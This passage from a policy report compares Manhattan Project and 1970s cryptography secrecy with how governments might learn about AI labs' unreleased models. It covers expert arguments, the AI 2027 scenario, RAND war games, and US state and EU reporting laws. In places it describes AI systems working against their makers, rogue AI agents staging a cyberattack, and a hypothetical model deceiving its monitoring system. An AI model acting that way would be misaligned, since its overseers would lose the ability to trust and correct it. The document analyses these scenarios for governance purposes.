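Once the government organised the work, it excluded some of those who had raised the alarm. The encyclopedia article *S-1 Executive Committee* notes that the reorganised uranium committee had no foreign-born members, for security reasons. This ruled out Szilard, Fermi, Teller and Eugene Wigner, though they continued to do research. In 1942 the Army took over, which gave the military control over who knew what. *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the Army's ability to enforce secrecy as an important reason for the transfer, while the Nuclear Museum emphasises that the civilian committee lacked the resources for full-scale construction. The two explanations are compatible.

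Szilard, who had argued for secrecy before any official did, became a target of the Army's security service. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, feared that Szilard might leave it. He drafted a request to intern him as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war, but never sent it. Wellerstein (2015), in *The plot against Leo Szilard*, describes how agents followed Szilard at times and learned very little of interest. When security officials recommended stopping in June 1943, Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". In July 1945, while Szilard was petitioning against using the bomb on Japan, Groves was still looking for evidence against him. The letters in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* show that he asked Lord Cherwell, the same Lindemann to whom Szilard had proposed a pact of secrecy in 1935, about a conversation with Szilard in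 1943.

Groves had some reason to worry about Szilard, who knew a great deal, complained constantly and took his complaints to presidents. But while the Army watched Szilard, who disagreed with it openly, the project also had real Soviet spies, who avoided open disagreement. Gene Dannen, who has compiled Szilard's petitions, commented under Wellerstein's essay that Groves' security measures caught none of the spies.

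Probably only a handful of legislators knew that the Manhattan Project was building a bomb, though many more knew that something very expensive was going on. An interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number who knew about the bomb at seven or eight when congressional leaders quietly passed $800 million for it. According to a memo by Patterson (1945), then under secretary of war, the department had told the Speaker of the House and other leaders, and had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions. The project had about 120,000 workers, and other members had heard a good deal about it from constituents. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum as *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), Groves recalled advising the secretary of war on how to stop a congressman from visiting the plant at Oak Ridge.

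High office did not guarantee access either. Vice President Henry Wallace attended a meeting of the project's policy group in December 1941, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. His successor, Harry Truman, did not learn of the project until Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and did not get a full briefing for almost two weeks. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, written just before that briefing, Groves (1945) estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Truman had less than four months to decide whether to use the weapon.

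### Cryptography: a warning letter and two secrecy orders

Until the 1970s governments did almost all serious work on codes, and in the United States the NSA did most of it. The main practical difficulty was that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way around this, known as public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which is the only key that can unlock it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon produced a practical version, RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

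Nobody went to Washington to warn the government about public-key cryptography, as Szilard had done about fission. The NSA could read the papers when everyone else did, but it had an earlier chance to learn of the work because it reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. It had even approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. The proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to a declassified NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Hellman had tried to avoid trouble by asking the agency which topics to stay away from. Its staff would not tell him, presumably because the list itself would have been sensitive.

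In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that publishing cryptographic research might break the laws on exporting weapons. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

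Stanford's lawyer concluded that publication was legal, but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. At the conference that October, Hellman presented the work of two graduate students because the university would have found it harder to defend them in court. The students stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action afterward.

Patent law gave officials stronger powers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows potentially sensitive applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the patent. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980)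 found that the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 such orders over 40 years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Inventors could seek compensation, but had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945.

In April 1978 the NSA obtained orders against two inventions. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device. A group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai had designed a cheap voice scrambler called the Phasorphone. Neither Davida nor the Seattle group received an explanation. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the Seattle inventors had to stop trying to market the device and did not at first know which agency was behind the order. Davida and the Seattle group protested, and the newspapers took up their cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's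 in October.

Inman later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, who issued it even though the material was already public. But he backed the Nicolai order himself, according to the NSA's own account, which is quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The staff who intercepted foreign messages wanted that order. The research and communications-security staff opposed it, and one official wrote that it was "too late to try to close the door" on technology that was already widespread. Staff at an agency that both makes and breaks codes may therefore disagree about how to respond to news of outside work.

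Congress had trouble following these events. In April 1978, the month the NSA obtained the two secrecy orders, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* cleared the government of harassing researchers.

### Voluntary review and what followed it

Inman wanted a law on cryptography like the one that restricts information about atomic energy. Agency lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a new board hold back research for up to five years and made disobedience punishable by prison. The bill had no chance because Congress and the administration both wanted less Pentagon control, so Inman tried persuasion instead.

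In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the group's recommendations. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would promptly suggest changes, explaining them as far as it could. An author who objected could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could decline to take part or ignore the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented on the grounds that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

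By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and reached an agreement with the authors both times. But as the agency itself pointed out, a "blockbuster" paper could still slip through, and researchers have the most to gain from publishing a breakthrough. The scheme was easy to run because the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

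The NSA also tried to gain influence by funding research. In 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results, so he refused its money. The NSF eventually gave him the grant, on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision.

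The NSA also exerted control less visibly, through official technical standards. While IBM was designing the encryption standard banks would use, the agency pressed it to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made the search 256 times easier. Inman said publicly in 1979 that the allegation of tampering was "totally false", which the declassified history shows was misleading at best.

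Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, already had the main idea. By 1970, James Ellis had worked out there that secret communication was possible without a shared secret key, and called it "non-secret encryption". His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found one like Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ did not reveal this work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It had kept its secret for more than 20 years, but the ideas became public only about three years after Cocks' discovery. The NSA has since reconciled with the people who published them. Bomgardner reports in *Non-Secret Encryption* that the agency inducted Diffie into its Hall of Honor in 2020.

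The last attempt at control in this period was a criminal investigation. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. American law still classified strong encryption software as a munition, and from 1993 federal investigators investigated whether Zimmermann had exported PGP without a licence. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without bringing charges or giving reasons. By then people all over the world had the program, and a conviction could not have reversed its spread.

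### Why the outcomes differed

| Question | Fission, 1939–1945 | Cryptography, 1975–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| How did the US government learn? | Physicists told it, because they wanted money and secrecy | Officials read papers, grant proposals and patent applications |
| Who was in the dark? | The public, nearly all of Congress, and Truman until he became president | Researchers, who could not find out what worried the NSA |
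| What happened to publication? | Physicists stopped it themselves in mid-1940 | It continued, with voluntary review for about a decade |
| Whom did officials investigate? | Szilard, among others | Zimmermann |

War is the best explanation for the secrecy. American physicists failed to agree on a publication ban in April 1939 but accepted one in June 1940, when German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. A rough comparison between countries also supports this explanation, since French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission once they were at war in September 1939, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. The Cold War did not have the same effect on cryptographers, many of whom distrusted the government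 after Vietnam and Watergate.

Cost explains why the state took over fission research better than it explains why the research became secret. Szilard could not afford graphite, let alone a factory, and even Britain could not pay for a full bomb programme while fighting for survival, as the Department of Energy (2010) notes. Once the state was the only possible customer and funder, it could set the terms. Cryptographers, by contrast, needed little more than paper and a computer. When *Scientific American* described RSA in 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Adleman could also turn down the NSA's money because another agency was willing to fund him.

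A frontier lab has features of both nuclear fission and public cryptography. Its models are expensive to train, but private investors can pay, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them almost as easily as PGP. A government may therefore find a model easy to control while it is stored only on one company's machines, but nearly impossible to control after a leak.

Secrecy achieves less when several groups can make the same discovery independently. Three teams found in early 1939 that fission releases neutrons, so one team's silence would have hidden little. Similarly, GCHQ's classification of its work on public-key cryptography did not stop people in California and Massachusetts from having the same idea. But only Fermi and Anderson had the right figure for carbon's neutron absorption, and withholding it may have slowed others down. If rival AI labs are a few months apart, hiding the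 existence of a capability will not delay the others much longer than that, although hiding how a lab achieved it might. The same limit on secrecy would apply to the encryption findings of 2026, which went to the NSA but not to the public.

Courts played a small part in these cases. No judge ruled on the fission censorship, which was voluntary, or on the orders against Davida and Nicolai, which the government withdrew after bad publicity. Zimmermann never stood trial. But the prospect of a court case mattered. Stanford's lawyer doubted that a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge, and the NSA knew that any new law would face the same problem. Newspapers and congressional hearings then made threats politically damaging for the agency long before a judge could get involved. Neither the prospect of a court case nor publicity would have protected a researcher whose work was already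 secret.

With only two cases, which differ in many ways, it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed. Both cases are also famous, which makes them unusual. Davida and Nicolai are known because they complained, while most of the inventors under the thousands of other secrecy orders then in force did not. If a government quietly absorbed a discovery and nobody objected, historians may have no records of it. Some of the evidence for these two cases is also weak. Fermi's "Nuts!" comes from Szilard, who told the story many years later, and the NSA deleted passages from its histories before releasing them.

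The most important difference from AI is that scientists such as Joliot and Hellman wanted to publish their work, so officials had to find a way to stop them. A lab with an unreleased model already has commercial reasons to keep it secret. If officials also want it kept secret, they will meet far less resistance than Inman did, and probably only an employee would go to the newspapers on the public's behalf, as Davida did.

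Both Inman and Hellman later had second thoughts. Foreign governments took up the new methods more slowly than Inman had feared, and he told Corrigan-Gibbs that, in hindsight, he would have asked how soon good encryption could protect American companies. Hellman still thought that publishing had been mostly right, but it troubled him that he had decided out of ego, which he had realised while watching a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb.

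## Expert judgement: arguments, scenarios, war games and surveys

If an AI lab's unreleased model is good at AI research, it can help automate the search for further advances. This gives the lab a reason for secrecy that neither the cryptographers nor the physicists of 1939 had, since the physicists could not use one discovery about uranium to automate the search for the next. Most expert writing on secret AI systems starts from this difference. That writing consists largely of predictions from 2025 or earlier, so the events of 2026 are a partial test of it.

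### Why a lab might keep its best model to itself

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, set out the commercial case for keeping a powerful model in-house. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff. A lab whose model could do their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the income from selling access to the model could be small compared with the value of that extra research. Release also helps competitors, who can use the model in their own work. If the first lab to build AGI (an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task) takes most of the market, the leading lab has little reason to share its tools with competitors.

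Their evidence that this was already happening is thin, as they acknowledge. OpenAI finished Voice Engine in late 2022 and, by their account, made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the lab had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence, a newer lab, has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then in house. But OpenAI used the delay partly to work on safeguards for Voice Engine. The first two examples also show late releases, while they predict that labs may never release some models.

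An online debate in 2025 considered whether a lab could keep such a model secret during a "secret intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do most AI research and improve very quickly as a result, while few people outside the lab know. The sceptics' objections were mostly practical. Hundreds of employees would have to keep quiet, data centres are visible from space, investors like to see users, and foreign spies would probably find out.

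The strongest replies were about employees. Unlike human staff, AI workers cannot talk about their work with people outside the lab. The lab can read everything they write and erase their memory, so a few senior researchers could direct thousands of copies while everyone else did more routine work. Satellite pictures would not help much either, because a data centre that serves customers looks the same as one that runs research.

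The funding is harder to explain away. The cost, by one rough guess, is $10 billion to $100 billion, which is within the range of the largest privately financed gas and telecommunications projects. A lab could raise some of it by selling weaker models. But investors who put in tens of billions will want to know what they are paying for, and each one who finds out could leak it.

### The advantage of an informed president

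Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lab training AGI in secret to tell the White House. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that the lab's leaders would do so even if they were working against the public interest. If they didn't tell the president, an employee might expose the project and an alarmed White House might shut it down. If they had already briefed the president and asked for help keeping the technology from China, the president's first thought about that employee would be "Traitor!" The White House could also help prevent leaks and discredit leakers.

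This changes the calculation in the economic model of self-reporting, which treated the government as a single audience. If the illustrative lab, which stayed silent at first, can brief a few sympathetic officials in private and keep its customers, the net cost of disclosing falls from $350 million to $150 million. That is well below the expected cost of silence, so the lab tells those officials. But it then has less reason to tell anyone else, since the people most able to punish it for secrecy already know. Stronger protection for whistleblowers, which made the lab disclose in the simpler model, might therefore lead it to tell only the White House.

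Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between when a frontier capability first appeared and when it was announced. He expects leaders to lengthen this gap for AGI, while a few dozen people inside the lab judge whether the system is trustworthy. He thinks company leaders and selected officials would decide which of those people's worries to take seriously, and that the White House would bring in few outside experts because each one could leak.

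Kokotajlo's main precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from most of Congress while Soviet spies reported on it. The comparison may understate his case, because the Army needed Congress to pay for the bomb, while a lab with private investors does not need public money. But an employee of a private lab can go to a state government, a court or a newspaper without asking the president. Kokotajlo thinks that probably no other part of the government could shut down the lab's project without the president's approval. That may be true of an immediate shutdown, but lawsuits, subpoenas and nervous investors can slow a company considerably.

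Officials may also disbelieve a whistleblower who truthfully warns that a secret model can design biological weapons, because they have heard years of exaggerated claims about AI. One participant in the 2025 debate speculated that a lab could plant false leaks to make real ones less credible. Test results, logs of the model at work and internal correspondence would be harder to dismiss, and evidence of actual harm would be the hardest. A law that protects employees who speak but not those who hand over documents would therefore fail to protect much of what makes a warning useful.

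### Who should know, and how much

Even labs without bad motives have several reasons to limit disclosure. Thieves who hear of a powerful model learn what to steal. The news could also cause a panic, or lead rivals to cut corners to catch up. A government that learns how valuable the model is might take it.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because of the danger of a race, but he has changed his mind. He now believes that rivals are already going about as fast as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out through espionage regardless of what the American public is told. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that learns its margin is small can become less careful even if nobody can work faster.

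Kokotajlo proposes that labs publish the test scores of their best internal models once they pass a set level, along with a safety case, a document explaining why they think the public is not in danger. Staff could criticise the safety case publicly without prior approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use, while the weights would stay secret. He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the safety problem. He is less sure of these policies than of the danger, and his doubt is justified because a model that ten thousand people can use is not secret in practice. The plan is therefore of little use to an official who wants early warning without publicity, though it suits someone who wants the public to know.

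Stix and colleagues make the narrower recommendation that labs describe a highly capable system's abilities, test results and safeguards to cleared staff and relevant government agencies before using it internally. They also recommend that labs and governments agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. They suggest that the government could offer access to energy and better security in return. In the self-reporting model, this would increase the benefits of disclosure instead of relying on the fear of discovery.

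The fear that a government will seize a lab depends a good deal on which part of government knows about the lab's system. A civilian testing office cannot take over a lab, but a president might try. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises a more serious version of this worry. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. A leader with exclusive access to AI systems that could do their jobs would need far fewer willing people. The paper recommends that both the executive and the legislature build the technical capacity to oversee frontier labs, so that knowledge of a powerful system is not confined to one office.

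Sharing the knowledge more widely makes it harder to keep secret, because legislators are bad at keeping secrets and each new office is another target for spies. Officials on the Manhattan Project compromised by telling a handful of congressional leaders, which secured the funding but gave Congress as a whole no real check on the project. A modern version would need legislators with enough technical staff to question what they hear.

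### How the government learns in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and co-authors worked many of these ideas into *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario from April 2025. In it, a leading American lab called OpenBrain builds a series of models, from Agent-2 to Agent-4, that automate AI research. OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because only the executive can still stop the lab, and because officials might find out anyway and be displeased.

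| Month in 2027 | Who learns | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies inside the lab | Nothing yet |
| February | The National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Adds security terms to a defence contract, then puts military and intelligence staff on the lab's security team after China steals Agent-2 |
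| May | The president and close advisers, who have seen an early Agent-3 | Requires security clearances for the lab's staff |
| August | The Five Eyes allies, who get limited access | Wiretaps employees and draws up plans to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain |
| October | The public and Congress, through a leak to the *New York Times* | Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House creates a joint Oversight Committee |

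The president considers nationalising the lab in February but holds off because advisers from the technology industry warn that this would destroy what makes it valuable. The government instead gains more control through the defence contract. As a side effect of the clearance rules, the lab sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Britain hears nothing for months because OpenBrain had promised to show UK AISI its models before deployment, but had defined deployment as external release. Real laws also contain this kind of gap.

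In the scenario *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks a memo in October with evidence that the AI system Agent-4 is working against its makers. A new committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one possible outcome, a superintelligence obeys this committee, which uses its power in ways that are largely good for the world. *AI 2027* still calls this a takeover, and the result depends on a few people behaving well.

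*AI 2027* is most useful for its mechanisms, such as the loophole that excludes Britain. Its chance of coming true as written is tiny. A story with just six steps, each 70% likely given those before it, has about a 12% chance of happening in full, and *AI 2027* has many more than six. In July 2025 its authors moved their median forecast a year and a half later. They also warn that the gentler of the two endings is a guess about how humans might keep control, not a plan they recommend.

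### Exercises with players

A game gives the roles to different players, who may do things its designers did not expect, whereas in a written scenario the same few people decide what everybody does. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of what became Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI developers competing to build radically transformative AI. It argues that role-play has a good record in business, medicine and politics, and that it can reveal important decision points and gaps in research.

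The game began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and was given firmer rules the following year. Its three lead facilitators later drew lessons from the games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, under structured questioning by an independent party. They were struck by how destabilising races were, how hard it was to align the interests of companies and states, and how much depended on cybersecurity. The facilitators are experienced observers, but they also ran the game, and a game whose rules reward racing will tend to produce races.

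RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises that come closer to the moment when a government finds out. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They receive a scenario, argue about what it means and recommend a response. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 two-hour sessions in a year, drawn from nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

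*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions of the most relevant exercise. Players first heard from the intelligence agencies that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American lab said it had crossed a threshold amounting to AGI, and wanted direct government support.

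Players had to decide whether to believe the lab, and wanted the government to be able to assess a lab's claims quickly. Many favoured investment and looser energy rules, and players discussed giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act fast and bypass normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

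The order of events probably mattered, because players who have just heard about a huge Chinese programme are likely to see an American lab as an asset. They might have been less generous if they had heard about the lab first. The lab also came forward voluntarily and asked for help, so the exercise does not show how officials would treat a lab they had caught hiding a model.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players' responses if they blamed China were incompatible with their responses if they blamed terrorists or an AI system acting alone, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought that current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI agent was responsible.

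This is a strong argument for telling officials about a dangerous model before anything goes wrong. Officials who do not know that a lab has a model able to carry out such an attack may leave it off their list of suspects and blame a foreign state. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise in the series, which led to proposals for monitoring the spread of dangerous AI, better biological early warning and stronger intelligence work. These measures would also help officials find out about dangerous models for themselves.

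Games like these can show which facts players ask for, which options they overlook and where their plans conflict. If group after group asks whether a lab's claim is true, a real committee will probably ask too. But the games cannot show how likely the events in them are. Four or six sessions are too few for percentages to mean much, and players risk neither their careers nor anyone's life. Players also know that a crisis is coming, whereas real officials may spend weeks deciding whether they are in one.

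### What experts say labs should do

Surveys draw on more people, but their questions are usually about what labs should do. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about good practice, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with every statement, including one that labs should notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models. Several practices, such as assessing risks before deployment and letting outsiders audit models, each had 98% agreement.

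Experts who like regulation may have been keener to answer, but this can't explain the whole result. If all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed with the most popular statements, about 54% of those invited would still have supported them. The wording is a bigger limitation. "Before deploying" leaves unclear whether a lab should notify anyone before using a model internally, and experts who agree that labs *should* do something may not want a law requiring it. The survey is also from 2023, when models were far weaker and a promise to notify the government was a much smaller burden on a lab.

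When asked what labs would actually do, many of the AI researchers in the more recent interviews expected secrecy. The two results are compatible, since people can favour a practice without expecting companies to follow it. Together they suggest that what experts favour is a poor guide to what labs will disclose.

### Where the predictions conflict

The experts cited here agree that the most capable models will appear inside labs first, and that outsiders will learn of them late. Their agreement is weaker evidence because their work is not fully independent. Kokotajlo wrote the essay on secret AGI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, which Stix and colleagues cite in their report. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also ran tabletop exercises while writing the scenario.

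A more useful difference between the scenarios is how an informed president responds. In Kokotajlo's essay, the president sides with the lab against the whistleblower. In *AI 2027*, the White House has known about the models for months when the memo leaks, yet it tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has now established oversight. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. A briefing may protect a lab from a quiet complaint to officials, but a president facing an angry public has a strong reason to blame the company. Lab leaders who expect lasting protection from an early briefing are probably too optimistic.

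The essay also assumes that the president believes the lab, but the RAND players were harder to convince. Kokotajlo describes a president who lacks the expertise to judge a lab's safety case. Such a president would also struggle to judge the lab's claims about what its model can do. A government with its own testers would be harder to mislead on either point.

Officials in both the scenario and the Two Moonshots exercise were more inclined to help a leading lab than to seize it, and in both cases China was close behind. A lab that wants officials to respond favourably therefore has a reason to brief them when they are more worried about a foreign rival than about the lab's own model.

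## What the law makes labs report, to whom and how fast

A legal duty to report limits a lab's choice of when officials learn about its model. It also helps officials whom a lab would never brief privately, such as a state emergency manager. The US government imposed such a duty from 2023 until January 2025. Three US states and the European Union now impose the main duties.

### The rules compared

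President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. California followed in 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), and two other states copied much of it. *S. 8828* rewrote New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and labs can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

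| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Planning or training a model above 10²⁶ operations, holding its weights, testing it, or owning a large computing cluster | Commerce Department | Ongoing, with no fixed number of days | Defense Production Act limits on publishing confidential information | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the same act |
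| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident; assessment of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; every three months for assessments | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus developing or operating a model in the state | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; every three months; registration beforehand | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
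| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | Emergency management agency, and the attorney general for incidents | As in New York | Exempt from public-records law | As in New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Passing 10²⁵ operations; serious incident; release | European Commission's AI Office | Two weeks; 2 to 15 days; by release | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

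"Operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training the model. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must report incidents, but the quarterly summaries and the fines apply only to labs with annual revenue above $500 million. In all three states, a lab that learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

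The revoked order would have given officials the earliest warning and the most evidence. Labs had to report training they were still planning, how they protected model weights, and the results of tests for whether a model could do things such as find software flaws or copy itself. Owners of computing clusters above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report each cluster's location and power. A cluster at that threshold could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full capacity, or a month at a more realistic 40%. Officials would therefore have had a list of places where a lab could train a reportable model quickly, even if the lab told them nothing about the model. But a new president could cancel all these requirements in a day. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it.

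The state laws are harder to repeal but require less. They also use computing power as a stand-in for danger, so a lab that finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and not have to report it to the states. The California Legislature anticipated this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

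Fines of $1 million are too small to change a large lab's decision. The illustrative lab in the self-reporting model stayed silent because telling the government had a net cost of $350 million, while silence had an expected cost of $300 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine adds $200,000 to the expected cost of silence. A European fine could matter much more. For a lab with a turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. At the same chance of discovery, that would raise the expected cost of silence to $600 million, and the lab would tell the government. But the Commission could impose such a fine only if the Act covered the hidden model.

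### One model, from training to incident

Suppose a lab with offices in all three states plans a new model in January 2027. The lab is large enough for every rule to apply, sells other models in Europe, and expects the new one to need 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It never releases the new model. It files its quarterly summaries on the last day of March, June, September and December.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Who must have heard by then |
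|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Training starts | New York and Illinois have the lab's registration, which need not mention the model |
| 15 February | Training continues | The European Commission, if the AI Act covers the model |
| 10 April | Staff start using the model | Nobody new |
| 30 June | Quarterly summaries are due | California, New York and Illinois |
| 3 September, noon | The lab learns that the model has deceived its monitoring system | Nobody new |
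| 6 September, noon | 72 hours have passed | New York and Illinois, about the incident |
| 18 September | 15 days have passed | California, about the incident, and the European Commission if its rules apply |

The Commerce Department would have learned of the model in January under the revoked order, but under the current laws the states may learn nothing about it until the lab's staff have been using it for 81 days. New York and Illinois require the lab to register before it develops a model, but the lab has to give only names, addresses, major owners and contacts.

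The 30 June summary may also reveal little. The states require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but none requires the lab to name each model it uses. A lab that had not assessed this model would have nothing about it to summarise. It might then be breaking its own published safety framework, which has to describe how it assesses internal use, but an official would have to know about the model to notice. Assessing the model would give the lab something to report, which is the penalty for investigating that Arlen and Kraakman described. The lab can also choose a different reasonable schedule in California, but in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it.

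*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) starts the 72-hour reporting deadline when the lab determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. California's 15-day deadline starts when the lab "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about the start date.

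None of the state laws sets a deadline for informing CAISI, the NSA or Congress. State officials can pass on some reports, but their powers differ. New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other parts of government. California's law explicitly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' reports, but has no such provision for the summaries, which only staff with a specific need may see. A California official who found something alarming in a summary might therefore need legal advice before telling the federal government.

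A federal contract could stop a lab from reporting even to California. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a lab. If the Pentagon bought access to the model on condition that the lab told nobody else, the lab could argue that the contract overrode its duty to report to the state. New York's law has no such exception.

### Incidents that do not count

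The September incident might not be reportable at all. In all three states, a "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
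- a model's use of deception to get round its maker's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these could cover the imagined model, and the lab would be the first to judge whether the deception had raised the risk enough. The lab would not have to report a spy who copied the weights and hurt nobody. Nor would it have to report a model that broke into an airline's computers and did $50 million of damage, unless someone was injured or the model had also deceived the lab in a way that met the last test. Such events are among those a government would most want to hear about, because they show what a model can do before it does something worse.

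New York's rule was originally broader. The version the State Senate published before the 2026 amendment covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not harm had followed. The amended law requires faster reporting than California's but adopts its narrower definition. It also uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Matching definitions make compliance easier for labs, but they mean that an event that falls outside one state's rules will usually fall outside all three.

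The European Code is broader than California's law. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure throughout a model's life, even if the lab never releases the model. Theft of the weights would probably be reportable under the Code even when it is not under California's law.

### Three gaps for internal models

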